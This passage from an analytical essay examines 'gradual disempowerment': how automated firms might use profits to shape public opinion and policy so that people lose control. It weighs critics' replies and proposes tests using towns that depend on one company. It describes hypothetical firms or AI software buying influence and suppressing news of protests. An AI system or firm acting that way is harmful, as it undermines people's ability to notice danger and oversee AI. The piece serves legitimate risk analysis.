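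Version 1d is hard to assign to a row. Some officials in it become worried during months 6 to 12, and the factories start to cover the Earth in the second year. In early 2020, many governments closed schools and businesses within about three months of the first reports of a new coronavirus. If governments in version 1d reacted that quickly, they might act before the factories started to spread, which would make this a middle case. SammyDMartin and Clarke think the fast version leaves no time for repairs, so they would presumably put it in the row with the shortest deadline.

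### Economic power, opinion and policy

The timing model treats control of communication as something that comes from outside, but firms have to pay for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how money and influence could reinforce each other. It argues more broadly that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and governments through a series of small advances in AI, without any sudden takeover.

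People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems need them as workers and thinkers, and AI could weaken both kinds of influence. When one system goes wrong, people can often use another to correct it. For example, they can pass laws to restrain companies, or use public opinion to push a government into passing such laws.

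The correction fails if the companies can influence both public opinion and policy. A firm that grows rich through automation can spend some of its profits on shaping them. Friendlier rules and customers then make it richer, so it can spend more the next time. Kulveit and colleagues use tobacco and lobbying as examples, and they cite the production web. They repeated the argument later in 2025 in a conference paper, *Position*.

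A loop like this makes it harder to tell whether control of communication is a cause of the loss of control or only a sign of it. If automation makes firms rich and the firms then buy influence over the news, control of communication is a result of automation. It can still help cause the loss of control if it keeps legislators from acting. To show that it was only a sign, a researcher would have to show that the influence had no effect, not just that automation came first.

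The loop also may not keep growing. Suppose a firm spends $100 million on influence and earns an extra $50 million as a result, which it spends in the same way to earn another $25 million, and so on. Its extra earnings never exceed $100 million in total. If every $100 million instead brings in $110 million, its spending grows by 10% each round and passes $1 billion after 25 rounds. The argument depends on returns of the second size, or at least returns that last long enough for firms to pass the point of no return, and the existence of a loop does not establish either.

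### Critics and replies

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that strengthens the process but none that slows it. He thinks they leave out how people interpret what is happening to them, how they organise, the conflicts that follow, and the differences between countries. Any of these could redirect or halt the process.

In the example above, suppose that every $100 million spent on influence still earns $110 million but also provokes boycotts and hostile laws that cost the firm $30 million. The net return is then $80 million, so the loop fades out. Jedlička's objection is correct if real opposition is about that strong, but he does not try to measure it.

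Jedlička's historical examples give only modest support. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. He also cites the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded limits on AI, and argues that skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. He expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, so a country that automated later could learn from the others' mistakes. In version 1c, however, countries with strict rules lose business to those with loose ones, so delaying automation would be expensive.

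Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that expectations of advanced AI cause before the AI arrives. He compares the power of such beliefs to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. A prediction of disempowerment could instead turn out false because it causes people to resist.

This criticism makes communication more important. If people's reactions depend more on their interpretation of AI than on its effects, firms gain a great deal by influencing that interpretation. Jedlička notes that after a round of layoffs, whether the public believes AI was responsible matters more than whether it was. A company that could persuade people to blame bad management or foreign competition would avoid some of the resistance he expects.

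He also expects people whose income depends on AI companies to form a group of "AI-loyalists", opposed by a hostile movement. The loyalists resemble the people in version 1c who depend on the web and would fight to keep it. Firms would not need to deceive the loyalists, since they have a real interest in the companies' survival.

To explain why revolts are hard to predict, Jedlička cites theories in which each person joins only after enough others have. The best-known example, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, is a crowd of 100 people. One will start a riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, nobody joins the first.

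News that leaves out one early protest could have the same effect, even if everyone who stays at home is privately unhappy. In the timing model, people would have noticed the danger but would take much longer to agree, because each would think the others were content. But the firms would have to guess which protest mattered, and a single one they failed to hide could bring everybody out.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that people could respond to the problems as they emerge. In the timing model, this means the deadline is far away or people notice and agree quickly. Its author guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since an aligned system could be wiser and less selfish than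 the people it replaces. That would be a reason to hand over some decisions, but people would still want to know whether the system was aligned, and would partly depend on firms to tell them.

In an online discussion, one of the paper's authors argued that organisations develop and deploy AI more than individuals do, and that these organisations serve people less well than they seem to. An AI system that faithfully serves an organisation could therefore still leave people worse off. A critic answered that if AI systems reliably served their users, people could ask them whether a particular way of running society would end in disempowerment, and choose another if it would.

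Critics also suggest that people could keep their economic power by owning shares in the automated companies, or that governments could tax the companies and distribute the money to the public. A defender of the argument answered that it would be difficult to hold a share of everything in such a radically changing economy. Legislators would have to keep voting for the taxes, and companies could use their profits to oppose them, so the tax proposal is safe only if the influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is weak.

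David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, gave a reason to think that communication might hardly matter in the long run. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that liberal democracy arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. Once AI can do people's work and fight their wars, states no longer need such citizens. Competition would continue to push people aside even if everyone had an AI system perfectly aligned with them.

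If Duvenaud is right, public opinion loses its influence whatever the public thinks. Firms would have good reason to shape it only while governments still depended on their citizens. Control of communication could therefore contribute to the loss of control early on but become unimportant later. This fits version 1a, in which the companies eventually no longer need to appease anyone.

By contrast, one commenter on a similar economic argument thought that if people lost control without AI being misaligned, the cause was much more likely to be an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying than people's lack of economic power. Propaganda or lobbying could then start the loss of control, not just contribute to it. He gave no evidence for this ranking, and an economist could reply that propaganda needs funding and so still depends on economic power.

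### What evidence would favour each role

No production web exists, so researchers would have to look for evidence in smaller cases, such as towns that depend on one highly automated company. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure how much influence people still have. For the timing model, the useful measurements would be the dates when a danger first appeared in the data, when the public heard about it, when officials agreed to act, and when the town could no longer manage without the company.

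A single counterexample could show that control of communication is not necessary for the loss of control. This would be a town where an independent newspaper reported the falling water level immediately, but the town still failed to stop the company, perhaps because every builder in the area needed its concrete. If researchers examined many towns that had lost control and found none like this, it would be more believable that control of communication is necessary.

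To test whether control of communication is sufficient to cause the loss of control, researchers could look for towns where the company owned the newspaper and wrote the reports but residents could easily buy concrete elsewhere. If residents of even one such town found out and stopped the pumping, control of communication would not be sufficient. The claim that it is sufficient would gain support if such towns always lost control, however many other suppliers they had.

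One could test whether silence contributes to the loss of control by comparing towns that were equally dependent on their companies, where some had lost their newspaper for a reason unconnected with the company, such as the death of the paper's owner. If people in those towns took longer to notice or to agree, and more of the towns passed the point of no return, the missing newspaper probably contributed. If the towns did equally well with or without a newspaper, silence would more likely be a sign of the loss of control than a cause of it.

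The reason for the closure matters because companies choose where to spend their money. Campaign organisers have good reason to concentrate on close votes, so a rule that faced a flood of paid-for comments might have been in more danger to begin with. A simple comparison between agencies that received a flood and agencies that did not, on rules like those for gas heaters in Southern California, could therefore exaggerate what the comments achieved.

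The order of events could also help identify the cause. If a company bought a town's newspaper only after the town had come to depend on the company's concrete, the purchase cannot have caused the dependence, although it might have prolonged it. If spending on publicity fell sharply after the point of no return, that would suggest the company had been buying approval because it needed it. If spending stayed the same, the company might still fear its overseers, or its software might be pursuing the social status it learned to value from human managers, as in the 2023 story.
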